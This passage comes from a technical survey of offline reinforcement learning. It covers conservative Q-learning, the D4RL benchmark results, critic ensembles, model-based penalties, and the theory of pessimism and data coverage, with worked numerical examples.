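D = Σ μ(μ/β − 1) = Σ (μ − β)²/β.

D cannot be negative. Here it is 7.1, so the reduction is 0.71. Bootstrapping adds the discounted reductions from later states. If D were the same in every state, the total reduction would be αD/(1 − γ), which is 71 when γ = 0.99.

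When μ is the policy under evaluation, CQL's estimate of that policy's value in a state is therefore at most the true value. The bound does not cover every action, and in the example the common action's estimate ends up above its target. Dropping the term that raises the values of recorded actions would bound every action value and give estimates of 0.99 and 0.60, but these would be lower than necessary. On one Hopper dataset, that version scored 1,028 points per episode, compared with 1,866 for the full objective.

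The proof for tables covers only states in the dataset and assumes that every action has some chance of appearing there. It also assumes that errors in the recorded rewards and transition probabilities shrink with the square root of the number of records, which holds with high probability. α must be large enough to outweigh those errors, so more data lower the required α. But the required α grows without limit as the policy approaches the behavior policy, because D approaches zero while the sampling errors remain.

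The full algorithm updates the policy continually, so the policy must also change slowly enough to stay close to μ. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the actor a learning rate one tenth of the critic's. They extended the bound to linear function approximation and, under a simplified theory, to very wide networks, and left a rigorous analysis of deep networks for later work.

### An implicit behavior constraint

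Subtracting α(π/β − 1) from every target has the same effect as subtracting it from every reward. With exact values and μ equal to the learned policy π, CQL therefore finds the policy that maximizes

(return in the recorded data) − α/(1 − γ) × (average D between π and β).

This return is what the policy would earn if transition probabilities matched the frequencies in the dataset. CQL is thus equivalent to a behavior constraint that measures distance with D, the chi-squared divergence.

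Consider again the state with two actions worth 1 and 0, in which the behavior policy takes the better one 5% of the time. If the episode ends after this choice, the best probability p of the better action is

p = 0.05 + 0.02375/α,

up to a maximum of 1. With α = 1 it is 7%, with α = 0.1 it is 29%, and with α at or below 0.025 the policy always takes the better action.

With neural networks, changing the critic can still have a different effect from constraining the actor. On Hopper, Kumar and colleagues compared the values of recorded actions with the highest value among random actions. Under BEAR, which constrains the actor, the best random action generally had the higher value. With expert data, this gap kept growing and the policy eventually got worse. Under CQL, which changes the critic, the recorded actions usually had higher values, and performance did not collapse.

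### The D4RL benchmark

Most early tests of offline methods used data from a single agent in training. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, assembled a more varied set of simulated tasks:

- For the walking robots, a "medium" dataset comes from a partly trained SAC agent. "Medium-replay" contains everything that agent experienced up to that point, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data equally.
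- The AntMaze data come from a robot that follows a planner's waypoints, often toward goals other than the one used in the test.
- In the Adroit tasks, a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom twirls a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball. Some of its datasets contain only 25 human demonstrations.

Fu and colleagues also set aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final comparison. They found that existing methods did about as well on medium-expert data, where half the transitions came from an expert, as on medium data alone, except on Hopper. They acknowledged that the benchmark did not explore random environments in depth, so it is a weak test of errors caused by lucky outcomes. D4RL remains in use. *Minari* (2026) describes a public library of 338 datasets and lists 31 in its D4RL collection.

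### Results in 2020

CQL's largest gains came from mixed data, mazes and small datasets. The Atari rows below give game scores after training on 1% of a DQN agent's history, and the other rows give D4RL scores, from 0 for random behavior to 100 for an expert:

| Data | Best earlier method | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 53 | 93 |
| Walker2d, random and expert | 3 | 91 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 11 | 111 |
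| Medium AntMaze, two datasets | 0 and 8 | 61 and 54 |
| Large AntMaze, two datasets | 0 and 0 | 16 and 15 |
| Breakout, 1% | 11 | 61 |
| Q*bert, 1% | 384 | 14,012 |
| Asterix, 1% | 387 | 592 |

On data from a single policy, CQL only roughly matched the best earlier methods. In the hand tasks, the better of its two versions scored 56 on the human pen data, compared with 34 for imitation, but on the larger pen dataset it scored 40 and imitation scored 57. It scored below 10 on the other three hand tasks. With 10% of the Atari data, CQL fell behind a competing method in Seaquest and Asterix. Its Asterix score was 156, lower than with 1% of the data, though the two experiments used different values of α.

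Some of the comparisons are doubtful. The results list identical scores for all five competing methods on two Walker2d datasets, which looks like a copying error. One of these is the medium-expert dataset, where CQL scored 99 and the best competitor supposedly scored 11.

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* includes reruns on a corrected version of the walking datasets, with three million updates. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, imitation scored 90, BEAR 107 and CQL 109. BCQ, which was missing from the original comparison, averaged 103 on the three medium-expert datasets, against 100 for CQL. CQL did better on the medium-replay data, averaging 69 against 53 for BCQ. On the human pen data, CQL scored 35 in the rerun instead of 56, and its performance declined after about 200,000 updates.

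### Predicted and actual returns

To check the bound, Kumar and colleagues subtracted each policy's actual discounted return from the value its critic predicted. A negative difference means that the critic was pessimistic:

| Method | Hopper, medium-expert | Hopper, medium-replay | Hopper, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −43 | −11 | −7 |
| CQL without the upward term | −151 | −23 | −157 |
| BEAR | +66 | +1,399 | +4 |
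| Minimum of 2 critics | +3.7 million | +15 million | +26 trillion |
| Minimum of 20 critics | +24,050 | +2,470 | +885,000 |

CQL's policy from the medium-expert data earned about 3,600 points in an episode of at most 1,000 steps, so its discounted return would be a few hundred points with γ = 0.99. CQL's errors were therefore negative and modest relative to that return. But the reported errors are averages over states on one robot, so they cannot show that the bound holds in every state.

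The result also depended on tuning. For most experiments, the program adjusted α automatically, raising it whenever the gap between the downward and upward terms exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 2, α sometimes reached the millions and the estimates fell to around minus one million. With a threshold of 10, some estimates on human data rose above a million. A threshold of 5 worked on the human data. Kumar and colleagues could use the predicted values to choose between these settings without running the policy.

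### Disagreement among many critics

CQL penalizes an action for being rare, even if the critic can estimate its value well from similar actions. An alternative is to train several critics and penalize actions for which their value estimates differ. Training fits all the critics to the recorded actions, so their estimates should differ more for unfamiliar ones.

SAC-N extends TD3's clipped target from two critics to N, and uses the lowest of the N estimates in both the target and the actor's objective. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the gap between the mean estimate and the lowest one grows slowly with N. It averages 1.54σ with 10 critics, and doubling it takes about 500. In measurements on HalfCheetah, taking the minimum lowered the values of random actions much more than those of recorded actions, and the difference grew with N.

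SAC-N needed 10 critics for HalfCheetah and 20 for most Walker2d datasets, but 200 to 500 for Hopper. That fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that even 20 critics greatly overestimated values on Hopper. With 500 critics, SAC-N scored 100 on Hopper's medium dataset, while the rerun of CQL scored 62.

Hopper needs so many critics because they tend to make similar errors. Suppose two critics both value a recorded action at 10, and both estimates rise by 3 for each unit of distance from it. One unit away, both predict 13, so taking the minimum does not lower the estimate. If one estimate rose by 3 and the other fell by 3, the minimum would be 7.

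EDAC, introduced in the same work, adds a term to the critics' loss that makes their gradients at recorded actions point in different directions. It needed 50 critics for Hopper and 10 for the other two robots. On Hopper's medium data, 50 critics scored 7 without this term and 102 when it had a weight of 0.5, but a weight of 5 reduced the score to 76. On random data, any positive weight lowered the score. The developers chose the number of critics and the weight separately for different tasks, using the same scores they reported.

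Training many critics takes less time than their number suggests, because a graphics processor can run them in parallel. A thousand updates on Hopper took 31 seconds with EDAC, 38 with CQL and 44 with SAC-N using 500 critics, though SAC-N used more than three times as much memory as CQL. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still mentions the large ensemble as a drawback of SAC-N.

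Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use only two critics. They compute a lower confidence bound by taking the average of the two estimates and subtracting half their difference, multiplied by a weight. The weight was 1 in every test, which makes the bound equal to the lower of the two estimates, as in TD3. The new step is to shift the actor's action slightly in the direction that raises this bound fastest, and to train on the shifted action. The shift shrinks to zero during training.

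### Uncertainty about a learned model

Other methods use the dataset to train a model of the environment, which predicts the next state and reward after an action, and then train the agent in this simulation. A policy that maximizes simulated reward will also exploit the model's errors, so the penalty has to apply to the model's predictions.

MOPO (2020) subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each simulated reward. If two actions have predicted rewards of 1.0 and 1.5 with uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.8, and the multiple is 1, the adjusted rewards are 0.9 and 0.7. MOReL (2020) instead trains several models and treats a state-action pair as unknown if the models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair ends the simulated episode with a large negative reward. COMBO (2021) avoids estimating uncertainty by applying CQL's objective to the simulation, lowering the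 values of simulated state-action pairs and raising those of recorded ones.

*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* also includes a rerun of MOReL. These are average scores over the three walking robots:

| Data | Imitation | CQL | MOReL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 14 | 31 | 27 | 23 |
| Medium | 56 | 63 | 73 | 85 | 87 |
| Medium-replay | 25 | 69 | 56 | 81 | 83 |
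| Medium-expert | 63 | 100 | 98 | 111 | 111 |
| Expert | 103 | 104 | 50 | 108 | 111 |

MOReL did best on random data, which include the results of many different actions. On expert data, it scored half as high as imitation learning, and only 8 on HalfCheetah. Expert data cover few actions, so a model trained on them has little evidence about what happens after a mistake.

The ensembles' lead did not extend to very small datasets. On the human pen data (5,000 transitions), SAC-N scored 10, imitation 26 and EDAC 52.

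### Too much pessimism

A penalty strong enough to remove falsely high values can also keep the policy from choosing good actions. On Hopper's medium data, CQL's score fell from 62 with 2 critics to 44 with 100, although SAC-N improved as critics were added. CQL already lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, and taking the minimum across critics lowers them again.

Good behavior that is rare in the dataset is especially at risk of being undervalued. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) mixed random and expert data into datasets of one million transitions. As the random share rose from 50% to 90%, which still left 100,000 expert transitions, CQL's performance fell on both Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

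CQL's distance penalty is one possible explanation. If the behavior policy takes the expert's action with probability b, always taking that action gives D = 1/b − 1, which is 1 when b is 50% and 9 when b is 10%. This assumes that the random and expert policies visit the same states, which is seldom true for walking robots because a robot that moves at random soon falls over. The experiment also reduced the amount of expert data, not just its share, so excessive pessimism may account for only part of the decline.

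Zhang and colleagues responded in two ways. They grouped similar transitions into clusters and sampled the small clusters more often. They also changed the penalty so that it counts only the part of D above a tolerance Δ. They did this by multiplying the upward term by 1 + δ, where δ is the smaller of D and Δ. In a table, the solution becomes

Q = y − α(μ/β − 1 − δ).

With Δ = 2, the values in the earlier example rise from 1.09 and 0.70 to 1.29 and 0.90. Every action in the state gains the same amount, αδ, so the rare action still looks worse. The change makes states where the policy departs from the data more attractive, but does not directly change which action looks best in those states.

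### Conservative Peng's Q(λ)

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept CQL's penalty and replaced its one-step target. Like the TD(λ) targets that Thrun and Schwartz recommended in 1993, the new target uses several recorded rewards. The program works backward through five recorded steps with the formula

Gᵢ = rᵢ + γ[(1 − λ)Q(sᵢ₊₁, π(sᵢ₊₁)) + λGᵢ₊₁].

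The target gives weight 1 − λ to the critic's value for the learned policy's action and weight λ to the value of the recorded path. Suppose the reward is 0, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5. If the critic values the policy's action at 5 and the recorded path is worth 2, the target is 3.47 instead of 4.95. If an excessive penalty lowers the critic's value to −10, the target is −3.96 instead of −9.9. The critic's errors in either direction affect the target less, so a smaller α is enough to control overestimation.

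However, repeated updates no longer converge to the value of the learned policy. Without the penalty, they converge to the value of a mixture that follows the behavior policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. They also converge faster. With γ = 0.99, each exact update reduces the largest error to at most 99% of its previous size when λ = 0, and to at most 98% when λ = 0.5.

Kim and Oh prove that, apart from sampling error, the mixture performs at least as well as the behavior policy. They write that earlier conservative methods had not achieved this, but Kumar and colleagues' analysis already contains the same inequality for λ = 0. The guarantee does not cover the learned policy by itself.

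The method, CPQL, improved on CQL in all three groups of D4RL tasks. MCQ and EPQ are earlier attempts to make CQL less pessimistic; EPQ, for example, penalizes only states where the data cover too few actions. These are total scores:

| Method | 15 walking datasets | 8 hand datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 1,010 | 94 | 304 |
| IQL | 1,033 | 118 | 378 |
| MCQ | 1,188 | 124 | 278 |
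| EPQ | 1,194 | 129 | 326 |
| CPQL | 1,252 | 167 | 398 |

The gains over CQL were large on Hopper's random data (from 8 to 32) and in the large mazes (from about 15 to 42 and 47), but the score on one dataset for the smallest maze fell from 84 to 69. MCQ did much better than CQL at walking but slightly worse in the mazes, so reducing pessimism does not always help.

Kim and Oh did not compare CPQL with large ensembles. On the same 15 walking datasets, EDAC's scores from 2021 add up to 1,243, almost the same as CPQL's total. EDAC used 10 to 50 critics and three million updates, while CPQL used two critics and one million updates.

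CPQL was also less sensitive to α. On Walker2d, it performed well over a wide range of α values, including small ones, while CQL's scores changed sharply. Kim and Oh also let agents continue learning in the environment after offline training. Agents that started from CQL's values got worse at first, especially with a larger α, while those that started from CPQL's values avoided the drop or recovered quickly. Kim and Oh caution that multi-step targets can hurt performance on low-quality datasets, in which case setting λ to zero restores the one-step target.

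## 2020 onward: the theory of pessimism

CQL and the ensemble methods did well on benchmarks, but their developers mostly set the size of the penalty by experiment. From 2020, several groups of theorists worked out how large a penalty has to be and what it guarantees about the resulting policy.

A choice between two options illustrates the principle. Both give rewards between 0 and 1. A dataset contains 1,000 records of the first, with an average reward of 0.5, and one record of the second, with a reward of 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n independent rewards lies within

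b = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. Subtracting b from the average gives a lower confidence bound. With δ = 0.1:

| | Records | Average | b | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Second option | 1 | 1.00 | 1.22 | −0.22 |

A greedy rule chooses the second option because its average is higher, while a pessimistic rule chooses the first because its lower bound is higher. The second option's lower bound would overtake the first's after six records if all six had a reward of 1.

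Each interval holds with 90% probability by itself, so both hold with at least 80%. For that case, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give a short proof, which they call folklore, that limits the loss. Write V for an average, μ for a true mean, i for the chosen option and a star for the best one:

μ⋆ − μᵢ ≤ μ⋆ − (Vᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ μ⋆ − (V⋆ − b⋆) ≤ 2b⋆.

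The middle step holds because option i has the highest lower bound, and the other two steps follow from the intervals. The limit on the loss depends only on the uncertainty about the best option. If the first option is best, the loss is at most 0.08. If the second is best, the limit is 2.4, which is uninformative because a loss cannot exceed 1, and the pessimistic rule could lose about half a point.

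### One large overestimate is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, applied similar reasoning to whole policies. Let f(π) be the true value of a policy, f̂(π) its estimated value and π⋆ the best policy. The policy with the highest estimate falls short of π⋆ by at most

min over π of {[f(π⋆) − f(π)] + [f(π) − f̂(π)]} + max over π of [f̂(π) − f(π)].

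The minimum is small if at least one good policy is not underestimated by much. The maximum is the largest overestimate of any policy, so a large error on one policy can make the guarantee useless.

Their example has one state and 1,000 actions, with rewards of 0 or 1. The first action has a mean reward of 0.99 and appears 10,000 times in the data. The other 999 have a mean of 0.01 and appear once each. About ten of these will show a reward of 1, while the first action's average is almost certainly below 1. The greedy rule picks the highest average, so it chooses one of the actions with an average of 1 and loses 0.98 in mean reward. The pessimistic rule picks the highest lower bound. That bound is about 0.98 for the first action and −0.22 for an action with a single reward of 1, so the rule correctly chooses the first action. Adding more records of the first action would not help the greedy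 rule.

Few real problems have 1,000 actions with such uneven data, but the same thing can happen with policies. A problem with 30 states and two actions in each has more than a billion deterministic policies, and a dataset usually contains evidence about only a few of them.

To get a guarantee, let u(π) be a limit on the error in π's estimated value that holds with high probability for every policy, and subtract αu(π) from each estimate, with α between 0 and 1. The loss is then at most

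min over π of [f(π⋆) − f(π) + (1 + α)u(π)] + (1 − α) × max over π of u(π).

Suppose u is 0.02 for the best policy and 1 for the most uncertain one. Evaluating the first part at the best policy gives a bound of 1.02 with α = 0, 0.53 with α = 0.5 and 0.04 with α = 1. Full pessimism (α = 1) doubles the weight on uncertainty about a good policy and removes the weight on uncertainty about all the others. If the data cover every policy equally well, the bound is 2u for any α.

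Buckman and colleagues write that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1. Their bound does not show this, because it never gets worse as α rises to 1. A smaller penalty may still do better on average, but a worst-case bound does not measure average performance.

In this framework, a behavior constraint is an uncertainty penalty with a very crude estimate of u, one that assigns the same uncertainty to every departure from the data. The penalty does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the policy may never become optimal even with unlimited data. Buckman and colleagues expected better uncertainty estimates to make behavior constraints obsolete, but new methods still used them in 2025 and 2026.

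They tested these predictions on a small grid with 2,000 transitions per dataset. The greedy method did well when the data came from random behavior and badly when they came from an optimal policy, while imitation showed the opposite pattern. The method with an uncertainty penalty did best overall. On four simplified Atari games, they could test only a behavior constraint. The constraint usually combined the strengths of imitation and greedy learning, but in Freeway it barely improved on imitation, even with data from which the greedy method learned to play almost optimally.

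### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analyzed a complete algorithm, pessimistic value iteration or PEVI. Episodes last H steps, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there is no discounting. The program starts at the last step and works backward, repeating four operations at each step h:

1. For every state and action, estimate the reward plus the value V̂ of the next state from the data. After the last step, V̂ is zero.
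2. Subtract a penalty Γ(s,a).
3. Clip the result to between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that can remain. This is the estimate Q̂(s,a).
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q̂, and use that value as V̂(s).

The penalty must be valid, meaning that with high probability it is at least as large as the error in the first operation for all states, actions and steps at once.

Suppose that in the last step a common action has an estimate of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.05, and a rare action has an estimate of 1 and a penalty of 1.2. Subtracting the penalties and clipping negative values to 0 gives 0.45 for the common action and 0 for the rare one, so V̂ is 0.45. If an earlier action leads to this step with a reward of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.1, its value is 0.2 + 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.55. Without penalties, it would be 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

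To analyze the loss, let e(s,a) be the amount by which Q̂(s,a) exceeds the correct target, meaning the true average of the reward plus V̂ at the next state. Jin and colleagues show that the policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π⋆ by exactly the sum of three parts:

- **Spurious correlation:** the total of e along the path that π̂ takes, on average.
- **Intrinsic uncertainty:** the total of −e along the path that π⋆ takes, on average.
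- **Optimization error:** the total amount by which Q̂ for π⋆'s action exceeds Q̂ for π̂'s action, along the path of π⋆.

In the opening example, suppose the first option is truly worth 0.5 and the second 0.1:

| | Greedy rule | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.04 |
| Optimization error | −0.50 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.40 | 0 |

The same data determine both the errors and the policy, so the policy tends to choose actions whose estimates are too high. If the policy had been fixed before seeing the data, errors that average zero would make the first part average zero too. In a one-step problem, the average of the first part is Smith and Winkler's expected disappointment.

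A valid penalty keeps Q̂ at or below the correct target everywhere, so e is never positive. That holds wherever the learned policy goes, even though the policy depends on the errors. The first part therefore cannot add to the loss and drops out of the upper bound. The optimization error cannot add to it either, because π̂ always takes the action with the highest Q̂. On the path of π⋆, an estimate may already be too low by Γ before the program subtracts another Γ, so

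loss ≤ 2 × (average total of Γ along the path of π⋆).

The bound depends only on the state-action pairs that the best policy visits, even though the algorithm does not take those pairs as input. CQL's bound is weaker in this respect because it limits the value estimate, not how far the policy's return falls short of the best policy's.

Jin and colleagues gave a valid penalty for linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. In the special case of a table, which has one feature per state-action pair, the penalty for a pair with N records is β/√(N+1), where β is a constant times dH and the square root of a logarithm. They also proved that for any algorithm, there is a linear problem in which uncertainty along the best path causes a loss. The upper and lower bounds on this loss match except for the factor β.

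That factor can be large. With 100 state-action pairs and 100 steps, dH is 10,000. Even ignoring the constant and the logarithm, each pair on the best path would need about 400 million records before the bound fell below 100, the largest possible loss. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) analyzes a tabular version with a penalty of order H/√N, which reduces the number of records needed per pair to about 40,000.

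### Covering one good policy

Before these results, theorists usually assumed that the dataset covered every policy. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used a coefficient C to measure coverage of a single policy. C is the smallest number such that the policy visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as the pair appears in the data. If the data come from the policy itself, C is 1.

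In the example with 1,000 actions, the best action makes up 91% of the 10,999 records, so C⋆, the coefficient for the best policy, is 1.1. Each of the other actions appears only once, so covering every policy would require a coefficient of 10,999.

For a bandit, a problem with only one state and one step, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that choosing the highest lower confidence bound loses at most about

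√(C⋆ log(2N|A|)/N)

on average, where N is the total number of records and |A| the number of actions. The greedy rule has no such guarantee. For any N of at least 500, there is a bandit with C⋆ at most 1.1 in which it loses almost 0.3.

Imitation can have an even better guarantee. If C⋆ is below 2, the best action makes up more than half the data on average, so a program can choose the most frequent action. With C⋆ = 1.1 and 100 records, its expected loss is at most about 10⁻²⁴. But the programmer has to know that C⋆ is below 2, since the rule fails when it is above 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single setting of the lower confidence bound is optimal both above and below 2.

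With two or more states but only one step, pessimism does adapt. Up to logarithms, its loss is at most about √(S(C⋆−1)/N) + S/N for S states, and no method can improve on that in the worst case. For expert data, C⋆ = 1, so the first term vanishes and the loss falls as quickly as with imitation learning. For problems with many steps, the upper and lower bounds on the amount of data needed differed by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

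*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) extended single-policy coverage to general function approximation. It also argued that penalizing each state and action separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose an action leads equally often to two states, and the data show only that the values of these states add up to 1. Each value could be as low as 0, so separate lower bounds give the action a value of 0. But the two values must average 0.5, because they add up to 1.

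Their algorithm therefore works with whole value functions. For each policy, it keeps every value function whose Bellman error on the data is small, and takes the lowest value that any of them gives the starting state. It then chooses the policy with the highest such value. The resulting policy does at least nearly as well as any policy that the data cover, even if they don't cover the optimal one, and the error from covered states and actions shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data.

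The proof needs two assumptions about the set of available functions. The set must include a good approximation of every policy's value function (realizability), and it must be able to represent the bootstrap target computed from any function in it (completeness). Subtracting a separate penalty from each target can break completeness, because the result may no longer be in the set. The algorithm is impractical because it searches over all the functions and policies. Xie and colleagues give a practical version with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

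### The case for greedy and optimistic rules

All these guarantees are useful only if the data cover a good policy. Xiao and colleagues studied bandits without that assumption. They fixed the number of records of each option and considered the worst possible rewards, so the best option could be the one with the fewest records. Their rules choose the option with the highest

average + α/√n.

A negative α gives pessimism, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive α gives optimism. For every α in a range extending equally far in both directions, they proved that the worst-case loss is at most

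12√(ln(k/δ)/n_min)

for k options and a suitable δ, where n_min is the number of records of the rarest option. No rule can improve on this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. By the minimax criterion, which compares methods by their worst case, optimism is therefore about as good as pessimism. In the opening example, pessimism does badly if the option with one record is really the better one, and optimism does badly if it is really the worse one.

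This does not contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, whose worst case covers only problems in which the best action appears often enough in the data. That condition rules out the case in which pessimism performs worst.

The rules also differ on individual problems. Pessimism does well if one good option has many records. Optimism does well only if all the options worse than some good option have many records, which is much rarer. If five of ten options, picked at random, have unlimited records and the others have one each, pessimism has the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases. In simulations with two options, each rule was best about half the time. As the number of options grew, pessimism became the best choice in nearly all cases.

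Xiao and colleagues proved, however, that every rule loses far more on some problems than another rule that is also nearly minimax optimal. They therefore proposed dividing a rule's loss on each problem by the problem's difficulty, which they defined as the error in estimating the best option's value when it is known which option is best. By this ratio, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse.

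In the example with 1,000 actions, the standard error of the best action's average is about 0.001, and the greedy rule loses 0.98. The criterion penalizes that loss heavily, but it penalizes large losses only lightly when the best action has few records, which is when pessimism fails. It describes the situations that suit pessimism but doesn't prove that those are the ones that matter.

*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, under a known prior, choosing the action with the highest posterior mean gives the best average performance, so it does at least as well as pessimism by that measure.

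In the opening example, the better choice can depend on the prior. Suppose all the rewards are 0 or 1. If every true mean between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the posterior means are 0.50 for the first option and 0.67 for the second, so the second option, which has a single record, is better. If the prior is instead equivalent to ten earlier records with one success, the posterior means are 0.50 and 0.18, so the first option is better.

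### When coverage is not enough

With function approximation, even data that cover every policy may not be enough. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, collects positive and negative results for this setting. The last column shows whether some algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy, or one nearly as good as the covered policy, with an amount of data that grows only polynomially in quantities such as the number of features and steps:

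| What the functions can represent | What the data cover | Complete episodes? | Polynomial data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy's values | All feature directions | Not required | No |
| Every policy's values | All policies | Not required | No |
| Every policy's values | All policies | Yes | Yes |
| Every bootstrap target | All policies | Not required | Yes |
| Linear rewards and transitions | One policy | Yes | Yes |
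| One policy's values | One policy | Yes | No |

In 2021, Wang et al. proved a lower bound for offline problems in which every policy's value is exactly linear in d features and the data cover all d directions. In some of these problems, with H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to get within 0.5 of the best policy's value with 90% probability. With 10 features and 20 steps, that is about 10¹⁴ samples. The same two conditions would make an ordinary supervised learning problem easy, but in offline reinforcement learning, errors in the bootstrap targets can grow at every step.

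In 2022, Foster et al. proved the result in the second row, which is more surprising. Even if no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data, the number of samples may have to grow with the cube root of the number of states. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the cube root of that is about 10 billion.

The difficulty comes from records that no policy could have produced. Che gives the example of a cleaning robot whose dataset includes records of it on a shelf it could never reach. The program cannot distinguish these irrelevant records from relevant ones, so they distort its value estimates. Requiring the data to consist of complete episodes from a real policy excludes such records.

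A polynomial requirement can still be very large. The known guarantee for complete episodes needs a number of episodes proportional to C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε², where ε is the permitted loss. With C = 2, H = 10 steps, d = 10 features and ε = 1, the formula gives 1.6 trillion, before constants and logarithms. For the same H and d, the exponential expression (d/2)^H is only about 10 million. Polynomial and exponential requirements differ in how fast they grow as problems get larger.

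### From tables to deep networks

By 2025, the theory for tabular problems was largely complete. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) reports that researchers have settled the minimum amount of data needed by offline methods that first estimate a model of the environment. For linear value functions, the known guarantees require an amount of data that is polynomial in the number of features, the number of steps and the coverage coefficient. If the target policy visits state-action pairs that are missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite and no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

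Steier describes offline learning as poorly understood when the available functions cannot represent the values exactly. Che lists an open question closer to the solved cases, which is whether complete episodes covering one policy are enough when the functions can represent every policy's values.

Deep networks break several of the assumptions, most seriously the assumption that the penalties are valid. In tabular problems, the number of records gives a bound on the error, and linear problems have a similar formula. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the only uncertainty estimate available for neural networks was the crudest one, which is equivalent to a behavior constraint.

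Disagreement between critics is the usual substitute for a valid error bound, but it does not limit their error, because critics can share the same mistakes, as they did on Hopper. EDAC's developers chose the number of critics from test scores, whereas a valid bound would have determined the necessary penalty in advance. CQL does not measure uncertainty directly, and Che points out that it also does not meet the theory's requirement that estimates stay within the range the data support.

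The assumptions about representation are also hard to satisfy. A bigger network can represent more value functions, which helps with realizability but does not ensure completeness, because every function the network can represent adds another bootstrap target that it must also represent. Steier warns that applying the linear guarantees to features from an arbitrary deep network can create false confidence.

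Finally, most of the proofs assume that the program finds the best-fitting function at each step. In their Atari experiments, Buckman and colleagues needed about 250,000 gradient steps between target-network updates to keep the fitting error consistently low, whereas published methods typically used fewer than 10,000.

A programmer can check some of this before relying on a guarantee. Steier suggests fitting linear value functions to data from random behavior and measuring their Bellman errors on held-out data. If the errors grow with the number of steps, the features are inadequate. Where coverage is poor, Steier recommends estimating a range for the policy's value and waiting for more data before deploying the policy.

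## 2021 onward: disputes over whether pessimism is needed

Most of the offline methods described so far repeatedly evaluate and improve a policy, using behavior constraints or pessimism to keep errors from compounding with each repetition. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) tried a single round of evaluation and improvement.

### One round of improvement

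Their one-step method learns the behavior policy's action values, then trains a new policy once to maximize them while staying close to the data. For comparison, they ran the same code with several complete rounds and with continual small updates, using the same type of KL penalty throughout. These are average D4RL scores over the three walking robots:

| Data | One round | Several rounds | Continual updates |
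|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 75 | 57 | 59 |
| Medium-expert | 102 | 90 | 95 |
| Random | 7 | 11 | 10 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues blamed a process they call iterative error exploitation. If the critic's errors come mainly from the dataset, they are about the same for every policy, and the estimate splits into two parts:

estimated Q^π(s,a) = true Q^π(s,a) + E[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …]

Each ε is the Bellman error at a state-action pair that π visits. The errors act like a second reward, and each round of policy improvement helps the policy collect more of it.

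They illustrated this in a small grid where one state gave a reward of 1 and many others gave noisy rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A single visit to a bad state gives a reward above 1 about 7% of the time. One round often did better than several, because each further round spread the lucky rewards to more states.

On HalfCheetah, they also used new critics, trained on separate data from the same behavior policy, to evaluate policies from different stages of training. The new critics' squared errors tended to grow as the policies moved away from the data, but they did not have the original critics' upward bias. This is good evidence that reusing the same data turned ordinary errors into overestimates.

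The comparison put repeated improvement at a slight disadvantage, since none of the versions used two critics or an ensemble. However, one round of improvement is a poor choice when the recorded behavior rarely reaches the reward, as on AntMaze, where IQL outperformed a one-step method. The one-step method also still has a behavior constraint, so its success does not show that caution is unnecessary.

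Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, split policy improvement into smaller steps by training a chain of four actors with an objective like that of TD3+BC. The first actor stays near the recorded actions and supplies the actions for the critic's targets. Each later actor stays near the one before it, and only the last one acts in the environment.

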